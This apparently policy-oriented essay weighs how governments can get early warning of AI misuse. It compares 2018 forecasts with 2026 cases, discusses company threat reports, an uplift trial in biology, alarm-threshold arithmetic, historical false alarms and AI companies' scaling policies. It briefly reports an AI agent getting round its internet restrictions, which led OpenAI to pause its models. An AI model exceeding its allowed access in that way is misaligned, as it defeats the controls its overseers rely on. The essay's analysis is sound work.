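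Their central argument was economic. Researching one particular person and writing something that will convince them takes skilled labour, so most fraudsters send the same crude message to millions. If AI did the research and writing, more people could afford to commit tailored fraud, they could attempt it more often, and it would be profitable to target people who had not been worth the trouble.

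In the table, "on time" means the first well-known case came within the five years, by February 2023. "Early" means the misuse was already happening when the report came out. Several of the cases are known from news reports and police statements.

| What Brundage and colleagues expected | What had happened by 2026 | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored scams in bulk, by criminals who need not speak the victim's language | Scam centres in Cambodia use ChatGPT to write and translate messages. OpenAI first reported closing such a network's accounts in February 2025 | Late |
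| Chatbots that win a victim's trust in conversation | A chatbot posed as a receptionist for a fake dating agency, then passed victims on to people | Late, and only partly automated |
| Imitated voices used to impersonate people | A British energy firm lost about €220,000 in 2019 to a caller who, its insurer believed, was using AI | On time |
| Impersonation in video calls, "perhaps eventually" | An employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a call with faked colleagues in 2024 | Late |
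| Fake videos of political leaders | A clumsy fake of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender, in March 2022 | On time, but it fooled few people |
| Fake sexual videos of real people | Already spreading on Reddit in late 2017 | Early |
| Personalised messages that change how people vote | Experiments show that AI can persuade, but nobody has documented an election that it decided | Not at all, as far as anyone has shown |
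| Automated influence campaigns | Fake accounts with AI-made faces in 2019, and campaigns that used ChatGPT from 2024 | On time for faces, late for text |

The dates show when someone noticed the misuse, which may be long after it began. For instance, nobody knows how many fraudulent emails AI wrote in 2022.

Brundage and colleagues were right that AI would mostly spread and speed up familiar crimes, and that it would help criminals work across languages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a group that posed as law firms offering to recover money for fraud victims, and used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from its targets.

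They were less right in expecting AI to make attacks especially effective, at least for propaganda. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and the popularity of the account that posted them seemed to matter most. Easier writing did not help propagandists without an audience much, because writing was never their main obstacle. The fake dating agency reached its victims through paid advertisements and still had enough employees for a "Reception Team" and a "Supervisor Team".

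The sexual fakes show a different kind of mistake. Brundage and colleagues, thinking of politics, mentioned them mainly as an early sign that people would stop trusting video. In 2019 the company Deeptrace reported that 96 per cent of the deepfake videos it found online were pornography made without the subject's consent. An official watching for political deepfakes would have missed nearly all the victims.

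The 2018 list was also long. In one scenario, a cleaning robot carried a bomb into a ministry and killed the finance minister. An official who read the list that year could not have known that fraud by imitated voice would appear about a year later, or that the robot attack would still be fictional in 2026. The list was good for deciding what to look for, but someone still had to monitor for actual cases.

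### What the companies see

AI companies have the best view of the people who use their services, because they can read what users type. OpenAI has published reports on misuse since early 2024. One of them, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, exposed a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign on 8 October 2026.

KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes a Russian campaign that ran a fake think tank in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. The Russians also impersonated a Peruvian education authority and persuaded some schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. After a Polish news report about one event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for Bandera's supporters.

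OpenAI knew much of this because the Russians had used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told KJZZ that they were trying to do less work and that this helped get them caught. Normally only an intelligence service would see a rival's internal reports.

But people reporting to their superiors tend to exaggerate. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* adds that the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved. OpenAI could not confirm all of the operators' claims.

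OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 before he joined the company. The scale runs from one to six and measures how far a campaign's material spreads, which is easier to observe than whether it changes anyone's mind. The Russian campaign was rated five because politicians had commented on its material in public. It was the first campaign with that rating that OpenAI had disrupted.

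The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with real publications, an effort that was rated four. Its social media comments were rated two, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. OpenAI thought AI had made both groups faster and more fluent, but that their methods were much like those used before generative AI.

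In August 2026 OpenAI closed accounts promoting another fake Russian think tank, supposedly based in Israel, which published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. OpenAI judged in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that the campaign had reached relatively small audiences despite its elaborate construction.

These reports have serious gaps as an early warning. The Iranians' first articles appeared in July 2025, fifteen months before OpenAI published anything about them. OpenAI may have noticed them earlier, but the public had no warning until then.

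The company also chooses which cases to publish, and it sometimes has an interest in them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes a cluster of probably Chinese accounts that blamed rising electricity prices on AI data centres, which OpenAI needs. The finding may well be correct, and OpenAI called the underlying debate legitimate, but readers could easily conclude that opponents of data centres are repeating foreign propaganda. A company also has less reason to publicise cases that make its safeguards look weak.

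The largest gap in early detection is misuse on other companies' models or on private computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) noted that more and more of the people OpenAI caught were using several models. In a case OpenAI described in February 2026, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but status reports that the user later had ChatGPT edit suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. He described an effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts that ran AI models on its own machines.

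OpenAI learned of those machines only because the user was careless enough to mention them to ChatGPT. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average in early 2026, so for perhaps that long, a company's records give a good view of how people use a new ability. After that, a careful criminal can run an open model with the same ability on a private computer. The number of cases in the companies' reports could then fall while misuse was rising.

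### Other sources of evidence

Police see the victims of AI misuse, while AI companies mostly don't. The FBI published an alert about the fake law firms in August 2025, six months before OpenAI's account of them. OpenAI had the scammers' drafts but could not verify how much money they took. The FBI had complaints from victims, who could hardly know who or what had written the messages. Combining the drafts with the complaints would have shown much more clearly what AI contributed.

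Police totals are of very little use for detecting misuse of AI. Americans reported losses of $2.7 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2018, $10.3 billion in 2022 and $16.6 billion in 2024. Reported losses grew by about 40 per cent a year in the four years before ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and by 27 per cent a year in the two years after. The slowdown doesn't mean that chatbots reduced fraud, because the total also depends on how many victims complain and on changes such as the spread of cryptocurrency, which are big enough to hide AI's effect in either direction.

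Incident databases collect individual cases from around the world. Volunteers and editors compile the AI Incident Database from public reports, mainly news stories, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories automatically. These databases are useful for learning what kinds of harm exist, but their counts are a poor guide to how much harm there is, because a rise can mean that journalists have become more interested in AI. The databases also miss victims who are too embarrassed to tell anyone.

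Government assessments can draw on secret evidence from all these sources, but the public sees only the conclusions, sometimes years apart. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that agencies have enough expertise and access to check claims about AI without relying entirely on the companies. This would help agencies assess the companies' own models, but not models that criminals run themselves.

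| Source | Who selects the cases | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Company threat reports | The company | Rival companies' models, open-weight models on private computers, most victims' losses |
| Police figures | Victims, by deciding whether to complain | Victims who stay silent, and usually whether AI played a part |
| Incident databases | Journalists, then the editors or software that collect their stories | Cases that never reach the news |
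| Government assessments | Analysts, and the officials who decide what to publish | Attacks that nobody detects or reports |

All four mostly record misuse that has already happened. An early warning needs something that can be measured beforehand.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, compared with other tools. Researchers can measure it as they would test a drug, by giving some people AI and others only the internet and comparing how they do. They can do this without harming anyone and before any criminal has tried to misuse the system.

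Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public laboratory trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, these novices worked alone for four hours each weekday on tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that gene therapies rely on. A randomly chosen group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The others had the internet with AI tools blocked.

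The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, so the main result shows very little beyond the lack of a detectable difference.

There were some signs that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, though this difference just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

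After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 85 per cent.

The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Experts and superforecasters in a companion study had predicted 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. The actual rate in the internet group was 6.6 per cent. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to roughly 12.4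 per cent.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many people a better trial would need. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference, with the same kind of statistical test, each group would need about

8.6 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.124 × 0.876) ÷ (0.124 − 0.066)² ≈ 435 people.

That is nearly six times the number who took part. The researchers also measured progress through each step, which is cheaper and shows an effect sooner, but it is less clear how much danger half-finished work indicates.

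The models were also old by the time the results came out in February 2026. When the trial began in June 2025, the available models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the end. Opus 4 was nine months old when the results appeared. METR's time horizons had grown several-fold since o3, but they measure software work. Hands-on laboratory skill may improve much more slowly, and the trial can't be used to estimate the difference.

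The study also did not test the most dangerous users, because it excluded anyone with real experience. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and the laboratory and tested the steps separately, and they warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. The participants may also have used AI badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

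### The companies' precautionary ratings

Some of the models in the trial were already under special safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with protections meant for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out. That summer, OpenAI put ChatGPT agent and then GPT-5 in its "High" category for biology, also as a precaution and without definitive evidence.

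In an earlier uplift trial by Anthropic, people wrote plans on paper, and those with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The best estimate in the laboratory was 1.4 times, for a mixture of models. A person can copy a good plan without understanding it, but laboratory work also takes skills that can't be copied, such as seeing that cells look unhealthy. In the laboratory transcripts, models also confidently gave novices wrong genetic sequences, which an expert might have caught.

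The trial does not prove that the companies were too cautious. They had asked whether they could be confident that a model was safe, and an interval that runs up to 2.62 does not justify that confidence. The trial does suggest that scores on biology tests, where models now beat experts, greatly overstate what a beginner can do with a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over its design or conduct. The researchers registered their main measure in advance.

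### Two ways to misread the evidence

Misuse of AI can be hard to recognise, and people who have seen none often conclude that there is no danger. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but they added that this might mean little, because an email looks much the same whether a person or a program wrote it. At the time, 62 per cent of people surveyed at the Black Hat security conference expected hackers to use AI within a year. Nobody can now say whether they were right, because attacks seldom leave a record like the one Anthropic had of the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025.

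When attacks are rare, their absence is even weaker evidence that the risk is low. If attacks of some kind happen at random, once every three years on average, the chance of seeing none in three years is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent. Even if they happened once a year on average, the chance would be about 5 per cent. A period without attacks is also a poor guide to the future if the models available at the end of it are far more capable than those at the start.

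Generous and colleagues similarly argue that states would try to keep any breakthrough in AI-enabled weapons secret. They also acknowledge that, as of late 2025, AI did not appear to let small groups seriously threaten a whole society. A briefing that included only one of these points would mislead a minister.

Tests of ability are also easily mistaken for proof of harm. Generous and colleagues do this themselves when they cite a University of Zurich experiment in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15 per cent of the time, and remark that this is more than it takes to shift some elections. The researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Most voters have not asked to be persuaded, and a campaign must compete with its opponents for their attention.

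The experiment ran for about four months, and the forum's members did not know they were arguing with a machine until the researchers told them. This suggests that a hostile government could do the same unnoticed, though not that it would achieve much.

Fraud and influence campaigns produce many small cases, so a government that misjudges them can correct itself after the first few hundred. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking whether the evidence that would settle a disputed risk is likely to arrive in time. For biological weapons, the clearest evidence would be an attack, so governments will have to rely on trials like the one in 2025, repeated with newer models and many more people.

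## When is an uncertain warning worth acting on?

A government that waits for certainty about a biological weapon may become certain only when it is attacked, but acting sooner will sometimes mean spending heavily, or even going to war, over a danger that does not exist.

### Three false alarms

The scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared a German one. Fission had been discovered in Berlin, and in a letter that Szilard drafted in August 1939, Einstein told Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The German army started a uranium project that year. But by mid-1942 its leaders had decided that a bomb would come too late for the war, and German physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. In November 1944 Alsos, an American mission that followed the Allied armies to look for nuclear research, captured papers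 in Strasbourg that made this fairly clear.

By the time the United States learned that Germany had given up, it had spent well over half of the roughly $2 billion its own bomb would cost. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he heard the news. Hardly anyone else did, and the United States used the bombs against Japan, whose atomic research had worried few people. Starting the project was still reasonable. Germany had excellent physicists, uranium and a head start, and even a chance as low as Fermi's ten per cent would have been a high risk of Hitler having the only bomb. The mistake, if there was one, was continuing with very little debate after the original reason for the project had gone.

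Fear of a "missile gap" began with Sputnik. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1962 at the latest. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, using photographs from the new Corona spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now put the true number at about four. The 1958 figures were estimates of what Soviet industry could produce, but many readers took them as forecasts of what it would produce.

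Kennedy's officials knew within weeks of taking office that any missile gap favoured the United States, but they still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 a Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly announced American superiority. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to make up for Soviet inferiority. If so, the false alarm about a Soviet lead helped bring Soviet missiles within 150 km of Florida.

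In October 2002, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons and warned that it could have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Much of their case that Iraq had biological weapons came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion of March 2003, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. Langan Riekhof and Lin count the absence of these weapons as itself a surprise for both analysts and policymakers.

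The war killed about 4,500 American soldiers and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The estimate contributed to the war by giving Congress a reason to agree to it, though the Bush administration was arguing for war before the agencies began writing.

### How often should an alarm be right?

Three disasters say little about how often a good warning system should be wrong. That depends heavily on how rare the danger is.

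Suppose analysts look at 1,000 suspicious foreign programmes, of which 50, or 5 per cent, are dangerous. Their indicator flags 80 per cent of the dangerous programmes, or 40, and 10 per cent of the 950 harmless ones, or 95. So 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, are true.

Most people expect a much higher figure. When the physician David Eddy put a similar problem about breast cancer screening to doctors, most answered about 75 per cent, although the right answer was under 8. Harmless programmes are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. An indicator can therefore catch four dangers in five, yet most of its alarms can still be false.

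An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of the precaution, L the loss if the danger arrives, and r the share of that loss which the precaution prevents. On average the precaution saves p × r × L, so it pays when

p > C ÷ (r × L).

If a precaution costs $1 billion and would halve a loss of $50 billion, the threshold is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 50), or 4 per cent. An alarm that is right 30 per cent of the time is far above that. The table compares three policies over the 1,000 programmes, in the same units.

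| Policy | Real dangers covered | Needless precautions | Cost | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act on every alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 | 1,000 | 865 |
| Act on every programme | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 250 |

With these numbers, precautions are worth taking even without an indicator, because the 5 per cent base rate is already above the threshold. The indicator helps mainly by showing when not to take them. Of the 865 programmes that set off no alarm, only 10 (1.2 per cent) are dangerous, too few to justify the cost of precautions against the whole group.

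A more expensive response needs better evidence. If the precaution costs 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 40 per cent, and a single alarm is no longer enough. If a second indicator of the same quality also fires, and its errors are independent of the first's, 32 true alarms and about 10 false ones remain, so the probability that the warning is correct rises to 77 per cent.

The invasion of Iraq is a strong argument for taking cheap precautions early and expensive ones only after confirmation. The cheap response was already under way, because United Nations inspectors had returned in November 2002 and had found little by the time the invasion began. Analysts had also interpreted many of the separate clues in light of one shared belief, that Iraq was hiding its weapons, so the clues were less independent than they looked and together were much weaker evidence than their number suggested.

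### Where the sum breaks down

Nobody has 1,000 comparable cases of a new kind of weapon, so the probabilities in real decisions are mostly opinions. This is less of a problem than it seems, because a planner only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. Sherman Kent's colleagues took "serious possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent. They would all have approved a precaution with a threshold of 4 per cent, but would have disagreed about one with a threshold of 40 per cent. If honest estimates ranged from 1 to 10 per cent, even the first precaution would be in dispute.

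Very large losses cause a different problem. If L is 50,000 instead of 50, the threshold falls to 0.004 per cent, and hundreds of far-fetched dangers qualify for protection. No government can pay to guard against them all, so it has to rank them, and the ranking depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

Some precautions also make the danger more likely, as the American missile programme may have done. Suppose that the precaution raises the probability by d, because a rival reacts to it. Since the precaution prevents only a share r of any loss, the added danger costs d × (1 − r) × L, and acting pays only when

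p > C ÷ (r × L) + d × (1 − r) ÷ r.

In the example r is one half, so the threshold rises by d. A precaution that makes the danger 10 percentage points more likely is worth taking only if the probability is above 14 per cent, instead of 4. Officials can exaggerate this effect too. Both sides held back "Window" for fear of what the enemy would learn from it, and both probably waited too long.

The calculation also assumes that officials respond to the hundredth alarm as readily as to the first. A stricter indicator might catch only 60 per cent of the dangers but fire for just 2 per cent of the harmless programmes. It would give 30 true alarms and 19 false ones, for a net gain of 701. That is less than the 865 from the noisier indicator, but if officials ignored a fifth of the noisier indicator's alarms, the stricter one would do better. Designers of warning systems therefore need to know how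 many false alarms officials will tolerate before they start ignoring warnings, but they rarely measure this.

### Preparing without a forecast

Some preparations, such as replacing obsolete hospital computers, are worthwhile whether or not a particular warning is true. In a 2026 report on AI that automates AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger never arrives. Such benefits reduce C in the formula. If a precaution that costs 1 returns 0.8 in other ways, the threshold falls from 4 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

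Washington's most lasting response to Sputnik was of this kind. Neil McElroy, the defence secretary, founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency, ARPA, on 7 February 1958. His directive limited it to the advanced projects he assigned, and within a year it had lost most of its space work to the new civilian agency, NASA. The broader description of its purpose for which ARPA (now DARPA) became famous, preventing and causing technological surprise, came later. These aims fit together because an agency that tries to build surprising things learns early what a rival could build. From 1959 ARPA also worked on better ways of detecting nuclear tests, which made another surprise like the Soviet atomic test of 1949 less likely.

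ARPA responded to false alarms as well. In 1982 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason, and some American computer scientists warned that Japan would take the lead in AI. ARPA's Strategic Computing programme, begun the next year, spent about $1 billion over a decade. Neither programme came close to its main goals. But ARPA also paid for DART, a program that planned military transport in the 1991 Gulf War, and later claimed that DART alone had repaid thirty years of spending on AI. The estimate is ARPA's own, but DART illustrates how research prompted by a mistaken fear can still be useful.

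George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, published an article called "Guarding Against Technological Surprise" in 1978, but he is better known for the questions he asked anyone who wanted funding. What are you trying to do, without jargon? How do people do it today, and what limits them? What is new in your approach, and why would it succeed? Who cares? What are the risks, cost and time involved, and what tests along the way would show whether it is working? These questions would also improve most warnings. A forecaster who has to name the mid-term tests has to say what evidence would change the forecast, and the NCSC did not say this in May 2025.

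The National Academies committee argues that a technology an army misses is more likely to harm national security than one it funds that fails. The 4 per cent threshold comes from the same imbalance, but the committee bases its claim on judgement, not figures. It adds that preventing surprise depends more on staying flexible and adaptive than on predicting the future.

Finkel, who served as an Israeli officer before writing *On Flexibility*, makes the fullest case for this. He thinks armies will never foresee enough, so they should work on recovering quickly from surprise. He argues that this requires doctrine that tolerates doubt, a varied mix of units and weapons, commanders used to improvising, and a fast way to spread lessons from the front.

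His examples include the German army's first encounter with the Soviet T-34 tank in 1941. The standard German anti-tank gun could hardly penetrate the tank's armour, so the Germans fell back on the 88 mm anti-aircraft gun while industry produced better weapons. Crews already knew how to use the 88 against tanks, and it had surprised the British in North Africa. The Germans had not forecast the T-34, but they could respond because they had a weapon with more than one use and officers free to move it.

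Flexibility helps only when a country has time to recover from a surprise. France fell in six weeks in 1940, before its army could learn much, and a country that suffers a nuclear first strike may not get a chance to recover. A varied force also costs more to train and supply than a uniform one. Flexibility is better suited to dangers that do their damage gradually, such as fraud or hacking, than to those that could do most of it at once.

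### Rehearsing the response

Planners can practise a response before the technology is ready. In 1936, when British radar was still experimental, the scientist Henry Tizard had fighter pilots at Biggin Hill practise intercepting aircraft using the kind of position reports that radar would later supply. By 1940 the Royal Air Force had working control rooms and a quick method for plotting interceptions, which were as important to the Battle of Britain as the radar itself.

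Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend similar preparations for quantum computers, which may one day break the codes that protect today's secrets. Most experts think this will happen eventually, so agencies could work out now what they would do if a rival read their old messages. They also suggest deciding in advance who will speak to the public and through which channels, and point to the crisis handbooks that Nordic governments send to households.

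Fast channels for warnings can also be set up in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House, which cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to under an hour in its first year. She proposes a similar channel for reports of dangerous AI abilities.

Rehearsal alone changes little, though. In 2019 the American health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a flu pandemic that began in China. It exposed equipment shortages and confusion over who was in charge. Much the same problems appeared when Covid-19 arrived months later, before anyone had fixed them.

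### Do appointed dissenters help?

Langan Riekhof and Lin want governments to appoint a permanent devil's advocate who would make decision makers consider unlikely events and prepare for them. Unlike existing contrarian units in intelligence agencies, the advocate would challenge policy as well as analysis. They offer no evidence that such a person would help. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit of this kind after the surprise of 1973, and the unit still existed when Hamas attacked in October 2023.

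Experiments on organized dissent have had mixed results. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students work on a company's problems. Groups that used a devil's advocate, or a structured debate between opposing plans, made better recommendations than groups that sought agreement. But members of the groups that sought agreement were happier with the result and more willing to carry it out, which matters to a minister who needs people to act.

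In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared a person playing devil's advocate with someone who really held the minority view. People who heard the genuine dissenter thought of more and better solutions, while those who heard the role-player mostly thought of further reasons for what they already believed. The results come from small groups with little at stake, but they suggest looking for someone who really disagrees instead of assigning the part. This fits Betts's objection that colleagues learn to discount a professional contrarian.

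In the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq, State Department analysts disputed the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and Energy Department specialists doubted that the aluminium tubes it had bought were for centrifuges. The estimate included both objections, but according to the Washington Post no more than six senators read beyond the summary.

Dissent works better when the decision maker asks for it and knows what probability would change the decision. In 2011 some CIA analysts were 95 per cent sure that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. A team brought in to challenge them put the probability at 40 to 60 per cent. President Obama treated the odds as about even and ordered the raid because he judged them high enough to justify the risk.

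Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any government project to build general AI have a channel through which staff objections must be resolved, not just recorded. A surrogate would argue the case so that the dissenter could stay anonymous. This would protect people who really disagree, which appointing someone to argue the opposing side does not do.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Institutions often explain away each new warning sign. One remedy is to decide beforehand which signs will require action and what that action will be. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

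The scheme had some effect. Anthropic (2026) credits it with making the company build better filters for dangerous biological requests, which it used for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required companies to have such a framework.

Anthropic loosened some details of its policy over time. In October 2024 it dropped a rule that its tests should leave a sixfold safety margin, explaining that the science could not support so precise a figure, and lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In May 2025, when it first applied the stricter safeguards, it stopped requiring its security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question did not depend much on such theft. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, but a company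 that sets its own triggers can always revise them when it is close to reaching them.

The largest revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It drops the unconditional promise to pause and separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's announcement gives several reasons. Thresholds that looked clear on paper proved ambiguous. Models passed the quick biology tests, so they could not be called safe, but the results did not prove them dangerous. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and better models were available before it ended. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the highest safeguards were probably beyond any one company, since a report by the research organisation RAND called its top level of security "currently not possible".

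The central reason was competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument concerns r, the share of the loss that a precaution prevents. Suppose a pause by every company would prevent half the loss and a pause by one company would prevent a twentieth. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 50, the threshold is 4 per cent for a joint pause and 40 per cent for a lone one. If the companies that carry on are more careless, a lone pause could do harm.

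But every company can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody pauses. A company also benefits from believing that its own pause would be useless. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments, though he thinks breaking them openly is more honest than breaking them silently.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to delay to match its competitors' safeguards if there is strong evidence that all of them can make a strong case for safety. These conditions are hard to meet because a company seldom knows what its rivals are doing internally, and Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the leading company is zero to two months ahead. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April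 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

The April update also clarified the trigger for AI that speeds up AI research. It applies when a model doubles the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities; doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. That rate is still hard to measure, as METR's later disagreement with Anthropic's risk report showed.

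As a partial answer, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests setting the level at which staff must report an ability well below the level at which work must stop. That gap has to be wider when an ability grows faster or the response takes longer to prepare.

### Proposals before governments

The two largest delays of autumn 2026 did not come from thresholds of this kind. OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models in September, after an agent got round its internet restrictions. Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. It also paused general releases of new advanced models and imposed a 14-day wait before newly trained AI may help with research on later models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and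 Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research runs continued, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it judges that its progress on security by January is not good enough.

Both companies now want rules that bind their rivals too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI infeasible and undesirable but says the industry must slow down enough to steer its development. He proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. UA.News adds that a regulator could ban the release of a model that testers found too dangerous.

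OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company could pass each threshold only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient, beginning with whether people can still monitor the models. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity alongside other evaluations. This is risky because perplexity hardly reflected the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI also complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether competitors follow comparable standards, the same difficulty Anthropic gives for dropping its pledge.

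IFP thinks thresholds could help people who disagree about AI's future agree on a policy. Someone who doubts that AI will ever automate its own research gives up little by accepting strict rules that apply only if it does. If a company crossed a threshold, IFP would encourage it to move computing power and staff from the riskiest research to safety, defences, or spreading existing AI, rather than make it stop work. IFP wants CAISI to draft guidelines with thresholds and "if-then" commitments, though it does not ask anyone to adopt them yet. It thinks the main value is in having already planned what to do after a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

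Two bills would give officials some of the signs they need. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would require them to report any internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research. Officials would still have to decide how to respond to these reports.
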